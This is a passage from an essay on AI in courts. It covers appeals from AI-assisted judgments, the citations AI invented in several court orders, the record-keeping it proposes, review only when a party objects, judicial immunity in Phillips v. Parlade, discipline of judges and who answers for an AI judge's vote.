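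The appeal court had little help in finding out what had happened. Wingate had ruled that he was not obliged to explain the errors, as Smith (2025) reported in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*. He also kept the original order from public view, so the appeal court had to get its copy from the state, according to the opinion as quoted in PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026). His clerk's use of AI came to light through a Senate inquiry. Even the corrected order cited a case that doesn't exist. This was discovered at the appeal hearing, more than a year later, according to an extract from the opinion in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026).

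At that hearing, one of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). That question can't be answered from the judgment alone, and two courts outside the United States have struggled with it too.

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned a father who wanted to move his children to a cheaper school. An acting judge had ordered that they stay where they were during the father's appeals. Lawyers for both sides agreed that the acting judge's judgment contained 11 faulty references, including one to a case that doesn't exist. All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two of them thought the result was correct and declined to discuss AI.

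The third was Judge Opperman, who had distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. allAfrica's *Acting Judge Told to Explain Possible Ai 'Hallucinations' in Judgment* reports her view that if a machine had really made the decision, this would have infringed the father's right to be heard by a court, but the father had no way to prove that a machine had made it.

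A judge in Oristano, on the Italian island of Sardinia, left a chatbot's reply in a judgment. The reply began "Perfect" and promised a paragraph of reasons in the style of a judgment. The Court of Appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge in July 2026. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* quotes the court's reasoning that the text showed the use of generative AI, but not that the judge had delegated the interpretation, evaluation or decision to it. The losing company's lawyers have taken the case to Italy's highest court, according to TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji. Teraz sprawa trafiła do Sądu Najwyższego*.

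The Cagliari ruling sets a standard of proof that a losing party can rarely meet. The company had better evidence than most parties will get but still couldn't show what the judge did before or after he consulted the chatbot.

### Drafts that lawyers wrote

American appeal courts have also dealt with orders that a lawyer drafted, apparently with AI, and a judge signed. The judges who signed these orders were in much the same position as a judge who affirms an AI draft without checking it, though they did not use AI themselves.

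In June 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals considered an order that cited at least one invented case in three discrimination lawsuits against a school district. The court reversed parts of the order and sent the federal employment claims back for a new decision, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. The order also contained other legal mistakes, so the invented case may not have changed the outcome. A month earlier, in *Payne v. State*, Georgia's Supreme Court had told a trial court to issue a new order without the false citations, according to EDRM's *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026).

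An appeal did not help a California man who had asked for custody of a dog, or at least visits. He lost after his former partner's lawyer cited two cases that don't exist. His own lawyer then drafted the court's order and repeated the citations, according to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*. The order stood because he didn't complain about the false cases until after he had appealed, which was too late.

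James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, proposes a simpler rule for the state in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026). An appeal court should reverse any decision that rests on invented legal authority, without asking whether the invention changed the result. The title refers to an old idea in American law that an appeal court can uphold a correct result that a judge reached for bad reasons, just as a drunken coachman may still reach the right house.

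Mixon's rule would give judges a strong reason to check citations. But it would have sent the South African case back for another hearing in the middle of a school year, even though all three appeal judges supported the result. The rule also wouldn't help the café, because the draft against it cited a genuine contract term.

### What reaches the appeal court?

Under affirmation, the appeal court receives one signed judgment, in which the AI system's contribution may be invisible.

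A mixed panel produces at least two votes and perhaps a dissent. Just knowing that the votes differed can help an appeal court find mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the panel got 33 of the 220 disputed cases wrong, or 15%, compared with 15 of the other 780, or about 2%. The court could therefore concentrate on the disputed cases, unless the panel kept its votes secret.

The votes also help an appeal court decide how much deference to give a panel. If two human judges agreed, the court could treat their findings like any others. If they disagreed and the AI judge's vote decided the case, fresh review is easier to justify, since only one human judge was persuaded.

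The AI judge's reasons are harder to review than its vote. Leis (2023), in *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000*, makes this point about American government agencies, whose decisions courts test by asking whether the official reasoned properly. He argues that courts can't apply that test to an AI system as they do to a person, and that they need a new standard for facts found by AI. An appeal court could avoid much of the difficulty by checking the AI judge's conclusion against the evidence instead of relying on its explanation.

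Both designs need better records than courts usually keep:

| What the court should keep | What it would tell the appeal court |
|---|---|
| The documents, instructions and questions that the system received | Whether the joiner's email was in the file the system used |
| The exact model version and settings | Whether a fault found later affects this case |
| The full output, saved at the time | What the system proposed; running it again may produce a different text |
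| Every edit between the output and the judgment | What the judge changed and what she left alone |
| The human judge's first view, and when she recorded it | Whether she reached it before she saw the output |
| On a mixed panel, each vote, its reasons and the order of voting | Whether the AI judge's vote changed the result |

Because of anchoring, it matters when people form their first view. In two experiments on legal decisions, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that when the AI system was wrong, people judged testimony more accurately if they decided before seeing its assessment.

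American appeal judges have shown that such records are practical. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and documented the exchange in detail. In *The invisible co-judge*, Mixon (2025) recommends that judges disclose their questions and the answers whenever AI informs their reasoning.

Judges may object that their drafts and clerks' notes have always been confidential, and that they need privacy to change their minds. A court could keep the record sealed and let the appeal court open it when a party gives a specific reason. But a party who doesn't know that the judge used AI can't give a reason, so the court would at least have to disclose AI use in every case. Brazil's courts already log the use of AI, and they could extend the log to include most of the items in the table.

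### Review only when a party objects

Karin Schwartz, a Californian judge, proposed an "agentic referee" in the Daily Journal in September 2026. She would start with disputes about which documents and information each side must hand over before trial. In the civil department where she sat until recently, the first free date for a hearing was more than four months away. Her procedure has five steps:

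1. All parties agree to use an AI system that the court has vetted.
2. The system receives the papers the judge would have received and may not look for facts elsewhere.
3. It writes a proposed ruling with reasons on each disputed request.
4. Both sides see exactly what it wrote, and either can object to any part.
5. A judge decides the disputed parts independently.

The judge might then have to rule on a handful of points instead of hundreds. Schwartz would exclude the most severe penalties, such as ending a case because one side broke the rules. She would also exclude cases where one side has no lawyer or is clearly outmatched.

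Schwartz recognises that the procedure conflicts with California's court rules, which require judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI material they use. If that means reading the whole proposal before the parties see it, the procedure saves judges almost no work. She thinks that testing the system beforehand and letting both sides challenge its work may be enough to meet the requirement. The procedure departs from the affirmation design because no judge has to examine a proposed ruling that both sides accept.

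Cohen and colleagues argue more generally for people to review algorithmic decisions only on appeal, because this costs less than reviewing everything and the person affected often has information the system lacks. They mention the "broken-leg" problem from psychology, in which a formula may predict well that a professor will go to the cinema but can't take into account that he has just broken his leg. The hospital letter in the detention case is a fact of this kind. Cohen and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence comparing their proposal with other forms of human review.

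The Estonian small-claims plan would have worked the same way, but Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied in 2022 that the project had ever existed. It said it wanted to automate procedural steps without replacing judges.

### The magistrate judge precedent

The best working precedent is the use of magistrate judges in US federal courts, which involves only people. Magistrate judges lack the lifetime appointments of district judges. Under 28 U.S.C. § 636, a magistrate judge can study certain major motions and recommend a decision. The parties have 14 days to object. The district judge must then decide afresh every part that a party has objected to, and may accept, reject or change the recommendation.

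For smaller pretrial questions, such as a dispute over documents, the same law lets a magistrate judge decide, and the district judge changes the ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Schwartz would give her AI referee less authority, since any objection would lead to a fresh decision. If the parties consent, a magistrate judge can enter the final judgment. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports a recent ruling that extended this power to appeals in bankruptcy cases, although two other appeal courts have read the law more narrowly.

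In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), the Supreme Court considered whether a judge must rehear witnesses to make a fresh decision. Raddatz faced a firearms charge and wanted the court to exclude statements he had made to federal agents. He said they had promised to have the charge dropped if he cooperated. A magistrate judge heard the witnesses and believed the agents. The district judge agreed after reading the transcript, without hearing the witnesses himself. The Supreme Court upheld this procedure because the law required a fresh decision but not a fresh hearing.

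*Raddatz* supports using an AI referee in disputes that depend on documents. It gives much less support where the question is whom to believe, because the magistrate judge in *Raddatz* had at least watched the witnesses. If an AI system recommended a finding based on a transcript and the judge then read the same transcript, neither would have seen the witness.

In *Thomas v. Arn* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed appeals courts to refuse to hear an appeal from a party who had not objected to a magistrate judge's recommendation. It also held that the law doesn't require a district judge to review parts of a recommendation that nobody objects to.

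### What would review on objection achieve?

Suppose that, under this procedure, the parties in the invented example of 1,000 cases object to 70 of the AI system's 100 wrong proposals and, hoping for a better result, to 90 of the 900 correct ones. The judge then decides these 160 cases and gets 24 (15%) wrong. Together with the 30 wrong proposals that no party objected to, that makes 54 mistakes.

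| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in 1,000 cases | Full readings by human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation, judges catch 60% of errors | 67 | Up to 1,000 |
| One human and one AI judge, second human if they disagree | 48 | 1,220 |
| Review on objection, parties dispute 70% of errors | 54 | 160 |
| Review on objection, parties dispute 20% of errors | About 97 | 110 |

With alert parties, review on objection is nearly as accurate as the mixed panel and needs about an eighth of the judges' reading. With passive parties, it is barely more accurate than the AI system alone, which makes 100 errors. The 70% and 20% are guesses, and no court has measured the real figure for an AI system's proposals.

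### Where appeals fall short

Many people who wrongly lose never appeal, and the café might not appeal for £1,200. In the earlier example, judges who caught 20% of the AI system's errors made 107 mistakes, compared with 48 for the mixed panel. Suppose an appeal court corrects 80% of the wrong decisions it reviews and never overturns a correct one. About 69% of the people who wrongly lost under affirmation would then have to appeal for affirmation to leave as few mistakes as the panel, even if nobody appealed the panel's decisions.

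People without lawyers may miss legal errors in a proposed ruling. The café's owner may well remember the joiner's email and object that the ruling ignores it, but she is much less likely to know that the ruling overlooks a statute on unfair terms. Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders, for people who can't judge the merits of their case. Courts would have to pay for them out of the savings.

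Repeated mistakes are also hard to spot when appeals are heard one at a time, because each appeal looks like an ordinary dispute about one invoice. Cohen and colleagues propose sending appeals about the same system to one specialist body, or grouping them, so that reviewers can see the pattern.

An appeal court may rule too late to prevent the harm. Wingate's injunction blocked parts of a state law for about 14 months, and Boston 25 News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* reports that the law would not take effect until the deadline for requesting a rehearing had passed. A delay that long would make an appeal useless to the 22-year-old, who might spend all of it in jail. US federal law requires a prompt decision when someone asks a district judge to review a magistrate judge's detention order. A court that gives AI any part in detention needs a similar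 review, with a human judge deciding afresh within days whether to detain the person.

The appeal court may also use AI. Mixon's *The invisible co-judge* describes *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, in which appeal judges on both sides of the decision consulted ChatGPT. If an appeal judge asks the same model that drafted the judgment to summarize the invoice file, the summary may leave out the same email. Using a different company's model would only partly protect against this, because language models share many of their errors. The appeal judges should therefore read the disputed documents themselves, which takes little time when the café has told them which email to look for.

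## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A judge who affirms an AI output has to give reasons for her decision, an appeal court can reverse it, and a disciplinary body can punish her. The losing party can almost never make her pay damages. On a mixed panel, the human judges answer for their votes in the same way, but nobody answers for the AI judge's vote unless the rules name someone. The best candidate is the court that adopted the AI system, because it can test the system, withdraw it and look for other cases affected by the same fault.

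### Four kinds of accountability

People use "accountability" for four duties, which often fall on different people:

- *Explaining* means giving the losing party the reasons for the decision.
- *Correcting* means changing a wrong result.
- *Being sanctioned* means suffering a penalty, such as a reprimand, a fine or removal from office.
- *Compensating* means paying for harm that a correction cannot undo.

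Suppose the café pays the joiner £4,800, and an appeal court then finds the email and orders him to return £1,200. That corrects the decision, but it doesn't punish the judge who never opened the email. If the café took out an expensive loan to pay the joiner, it may also have to pay the interest. Compensation matters more to the 22-year-old, because an appeal can't give back months spent in jail.

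| | Affirmation design | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The judge gives the reasons; only the developer can fully explain the system, and it may keep its methods secret | Each human judge can explain her own vote; the rules must settle who explains the AI judge's |
| Correcting | An appeal court changes the judgment; the court administration and the developer fix the system | The same, but the votes may help to locate the mistake |
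| Being sanctioned | A disciplinary body can punish the judge | It can punish the human judges for their own conduct, but nobody for the AI judge's vote |
| Compensating | The state pays in a few situations, such as unlawful detention; the judge is usually immune, and claims against developers are largely untested | The same, unless a new law makes the court or the state pay |

Even the state's duty to compensate is narrow. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to compensation for unlawful detention. But a detention order doesn't become unlawful merely because an appeal court would have weighed the evidence differently, so the 22-year-old could win his appeal and receive no compensation.

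### *Phillips v. Parlade*

An American ruling of August 2026 shows how little a losing party can get from the judge personally. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, was representing himself in his divorce in a Nevada family court. Judge Mari Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He took her mistake as proof that she had let AI review the motions without checking the result.

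Phillips sued her in federal court for violating his constitutional right to a fair tribunal. His obstacle was *judicial immunity*, which protects American judges from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. Phillips relied on its two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". He argued that a ruling made by AI without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that Parlade had lost her jurisdiction by delegating the whole decision.

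Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the claim. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, quotes the four questions that courts ask to decide whether an act is judicial:

1. Is it a normal judicial function?
2. Did the events take place in the judge's chambers?
3. Did the dispute centre on a case before the judge?
4. Did the events arise from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity?

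Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and this ruling concerned Phillips's own case. He had not alleged that anything happened outside Parlade's chambers, and he cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case "with prejudice", so Phillips cannot bring the same claim again.

None of the four questions is about how the judge reached her decision. By Navarro's reasoning, a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it has the same protection from damages as one who spends a week on the file.

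Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that she also left open whether the law allows a judge to use AI in this way. Even if a judge is immune from damages, an appeal court could still reverse a decision that the judge had handed over to software.

The facts behind the claim were weak. Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI, and a clerk who applied the heading rule too literally could have made the same mistake. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), a magistrate judge counted this as at least Phillips's tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with state courts. He had won none of them. She ordered him to explain why the court should not restrict further lawsuits of this kind.

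The ruling is still informative about the law, because Navarro applied the test to the allegation as Phillips had made it. Other courts don't have to follow her, but they would need a good reason to differ. In the Supreme Court's leading case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl. The Court held that he was immune. A judge who only signed a draft too quickly would probably have at least as much protection.

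### Why judges have immunity

Judicial immunity is closely connected with the right to appeal. According to a magistrate judge's report from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, before appeals existed, a losing party would ask for the judgment to be annulled and the judge fined. English courts began to accept immunity once appeals offered another remedy. Immunity also protects judges' independence, since a judge who feared lawsuits might favour whichever party seemed more likely to sue.

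These reasons also apply to a judge who uses AI. The café can recover its £1,200 on appeal without suing anyone, and a rich company shouldn't be able to frighten a judge by threatening to demand her chat history. But an appeal is a weaker substitute for suing when a party can't find out how the judge used AI.

Immunity from damages does not necessarily protect a judge from prosecution. *Judges don't have Trump-like criminal immunity, court finds*, from All Rise News, reports that a magistrate judge in Wisconsin declined to extend civil immunity to criminal charges against a judge accused of helping an undocumented immigrant. Prosecution would seldom help someone like the café, because a judge who approves a bad draft after a quick look has probably committed no crime.

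### Disciplining judges

It generally takes an appeal to correct a wrong decision and a separate disciplinary case to punish the judge who made it. Few disciplinary cases have dealt with AI, and they show that a judge is easier to punish for leaking information than for checking AI output carelessly.

In April 2026, Spain's judicial council fined a judge €1,000 over a draft judgment. His panel had already discussed an appeal and agreed on the result and the legal grounds, and his task was to write the judgment. He uploaded the case file to ChatGPT for help, then gave his colleagues a draft to sign that still contained parts of the conversation, including his request to make the text a little longer. He had forgotten to delete them. His colleagues reported him to the court's president, according to El Español's *El primer expediente a un juez por usar IA en una sentencia* (2026).

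The judge was fined for disclosing case information. The official in charge of the disciplinary case had also proposed a 15-day suspension for inexcusable ignorance of judicial duties, but the council's disciplinary committee rejected it by six votes to one. Taking into account that the panel had already decided the case, the majority found that the judge had used AI as an aid and not as a replacement for his own work. El País' *El Poder Judicial sanciona a un juez por usar Chat GPT* (2026) reports that prosecutors thought he had committed no disciplinary offence.

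If the judge had used a secure, approved tool, there would probably have been no ground for the fine. The same council told judges in January 2026 that human control over AI must be constant, real, conscious and effective. The ChatGPT case doesn't establish what penalty, if any, a judge would face for keeping the file confidential but approving a draft without reading it.

A bill in New York would make one kind of careless checking punishable. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that issuing an order with "fabricated legal authority", such as an invented statute or precedent, would count as misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide whether to impose a sanction after considering how far the judge was to blame and whether the invention affected the outcome. Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced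 the bill in November 2026, after judges in several states had admitted issuing orders with AI-made errors, and hopes to get it passed in 2027.

Like Mixon's proposed rule for appeals, the bill covers invented authority but not a missing email. A judge worried about the commission might even spend more of her limited time on the citations and less on the evidence.

So far, lawyers have often been punished more severely than the judges who signed their work. In the Georgia murder case where a trial court's order contained false citations, the state's Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and ordered her to take further training, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). In the California dispute over a dog, the appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000. It only warned judges to verify authorities before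 signing, and the commissioner who had approved the order is now a judge, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

Some difference is fair, because the lawyers supplied the false citations and the judges trusted them. But courts also impose clearer duties on lawyers than on judges. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, counts more than 60 American judges who had adopted orders or rules on lawyers' and parties' use of generative AI. Many of these orders and rules require people to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked the text. He found only two American ethics opinions on judges' own use of AI as of spring 2025.

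Public criticism from a higher court can also act as a sanction, but it may fall on judges who are open about using AI. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in an election case. The appeal judges weren't sure he had been describing the case before them, but they quoted Senator Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Colleagues who read the opinion might decide it is safer not to discuss their own use of AI.

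### One name on the judgment

The main argument for affirmation is that it makes one person, the judge, accountable for the decision. The café knows whose decision to appeal and whose conduct to complain about, and the judge can't blame the software or its supplier. Birss accepted this when he explained his use of ChatGPT, Legal Cheek reports: "I am not trying to give the responsibility to somebody else." Browning, a retired Texas appeal judge, likewise thinks ultimate responsibility will always remain with the "flesh-and-blood judge".

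In the SCHUFA case, the lender and the credit agency could each say that the other was responsible for the decision. A judge who signs a judgment cannot refer the losing party to someone else in this way.

Naming a person to answer for a decision is useful only if that person can explain it. Birss could defend his paragraph, but the judge who signs the café draft without opening the email can't explain why she gave the email no weight. She also can't say whether a software fault lost the email, or whether the same fault affected 500 other businesses. The court administration and the developer are much more likely to know.

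### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a more serious problem, which she calls the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

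One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at that height, reacted wrongly. Public discussion focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice and then suddenly put them in control.

An affirming judge could end up in a similar position. Suppose a court buys a drafting tool and raises its judges' targets, so that they have only 20 minutes for each draft. A software update then makes the tool skip scanned attachments, including the joiner's email. The judge who signs the draft has failed in her duty to read the file, but the court has made that failure very likely. If the court reprimands her and leaves the targets and the tool unchanged, the next judge will probably make the same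 mistake.

Judges are better protected than pilots because they have secure posts and immunity from damages, and can refuse to sign a decision. In the two federal cases from 2025, much of the attention went to the intern and the law clerk who had used AI, as in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). Junior staff may therefore be the people in a court most exposed to unfair blame.

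It is fair to hold a judge fully responsible if she had enough time, the right information and real power to reject the draft. She needs time to read the file as well as the draft. She also needs to know how often the system makes mistakes, what has changed since the last version, and which documents it received. A list of those documents would have shown that the scanned attachments were missing. She must also be able to discard the draft without missing a target or having to explain herself to a manager.

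The court administration controls most of these conditions. If it hasn't provided them, it should share responsibility for the error. A disciplinary body could ask for the court's targets and software records before it decides how far a judge was to blame. The New York bill seems to allow this, since it requires the commission to consider culpability.

### Does a shared vote spread responsibility?

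Critics of mixed panels can argue that a shared vote lets everyone blame someone else. A human judge who votes to detain the 22-year-old might feel less responsible because the AI judge agreed with her. If he turns out to be harmless, she can point to the AI judge's vote, and nobody can discipline or shame the AI judge.

Judges on a human panel decide together, but each remains individually responsible. When a court publishes its judges' votes, each judge is named and may have to defend their vote. Even where votes are secret, a disciplinary body can discipline one member for their conduct. The Spanish council punished the judge who uploaded the file but not the colleagues who had agreed on the result with him.

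The Spanish judge's colleagues also caught the problem before the judgment went out, whereas in the Oristano case in Italy, the chatbot's reply stayed in the published judgment. The colleagues noticed only because he forgot to delete his questions to the AI, so this is modest evidence that panels expose misuse of AI. But a judge who sits alone has no colleague who must read the text before signing it.

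The AI judge's vote has no comparable owner. How much this matters depends on whether the AI judge needs a human's support to win. In the invented example of 1,000 cases, the panel that calls a second human after a disagreement makes 48 mistakes:

| How the mistake happens | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| The first human and the AI judge agree on the wrong result | 15 |
| The second human sides with a mistaken AI judge | About 13 |
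| Both humans outvote an AI judge that was right | About 20 |

In each of the 48 cases, at least one human judge voted for the wrong result, so there is always a person who can explain it. The objection that no one answers for a wrong decision is much stronger against a panel of one human and two AI judges, because the AI judges could jail a defendant whom the only human judge wanted to release.

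### Should the developer answer for the AI judge?

Someone could still be made to answer for the AI judge's own vote, most obviously the developer that built it. But a developer doesn't hold public office, and its programmers haven't sworn a judge's oath. Browning describes a 2023 rule in which Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, warned lawyers that the people who program AI tools have never sworn the oath that lawyers take.

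American courts have said little about whether an AI developer must pay for errors in court work. In July 2026, a judge in New York dismissed a case arising from a lawyer's brief that contained AI-made errors. The judge held that immunity protected the court officials who had referred the lawyer for discipline, and declined to hear the product liability claims against OpenAI, according to Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether such a claim could succeed elsewhere, and the case didn't involve AI that a court itself had used.

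Affirmation may make it harder to win a claim against the developer. If the café sued the developer of the drafting tool, the developer could reply that the judge who reviewed and approved the draft caused the loss. On a mixed panel, nobody approves the AI judge's vote, so the developer would lose that defence, though it might claim the same immunity as a judge.

### Making the court answer

The court that adopts the AI judge is better placed to answer for it, because the court chooses the model, decides when to update it and can stop using it. New York, England and Spain already restrict judges to approved tools, and it would be unfair to put all the responsibility on judges who can't choose the software.

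A named official could publish the test results and approve each version of the model before it votes. If a fault were later found, the court would have to find the affected cases and reopen them at its own expense. An independent body could suspend the model and discipline an official who had ignored warnings. The contract would need to require the developer to report faults and keep old versions available, because the court could not investigate past votes without them.

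A legislature could also require the state to compensate anyone wrongly detained because of the AI judge's deciding vote, even if nobody is proven careless. This would probably need a new law, since immunity may protect court officials as well as judges.

Paying compensation could give the court a financial interest in how cases are decided. If the court had to pay for wrongful detentions but not for wrongful releases, its managers would have a reason to choose a model that led to more releases. The money should therefore come from general public funds, and the people who manage the court's budget should not choose the model's cut-off.

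A court could accept the same duties under the affirmation design, but they would be harder to carry out because the court would first have to work out whether a mistake came from the AI system or the judge.

### What published votes reveal

In the invented example, 40 of the 67 wrong decisions under careful affirmation began with the AI system and 27 with the judge. All 67 judgments carry a judge's signature, and nobody outside the court can tell the two groups apart.

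If a mixed panel published each judge's votes, lawyers and researchers could see whether the AI judge votes for detention more often than the human judges do, and whether its votes changed after an update. They could also look for human judges who defer to it. In the example, the first human and the AI judge agree in 78% of cases. If one judge agreed with it in 99%, the court should check whether she was seeing its votes before casting her own.

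If votes are published, a human judge who voted to release a defendant who then killed someone could face threats or a campaign to remove her, and fear of that could influence how she votes. German courts avoid this by keeping deliberations secret.

A panel of two human judges and one AI judge could compromise by publishing the AI judge's vote and the overall count, without naming the human judges. If the AI judge were in the majority in a two-to-one decision, the defendant would know that its vote had decided his case but not which human had voted to release him. A panel of one human and one AI judge can't offer this protection, because anyone who knew the AI judge's vote and whether the two had agreed could work out the human's vote.
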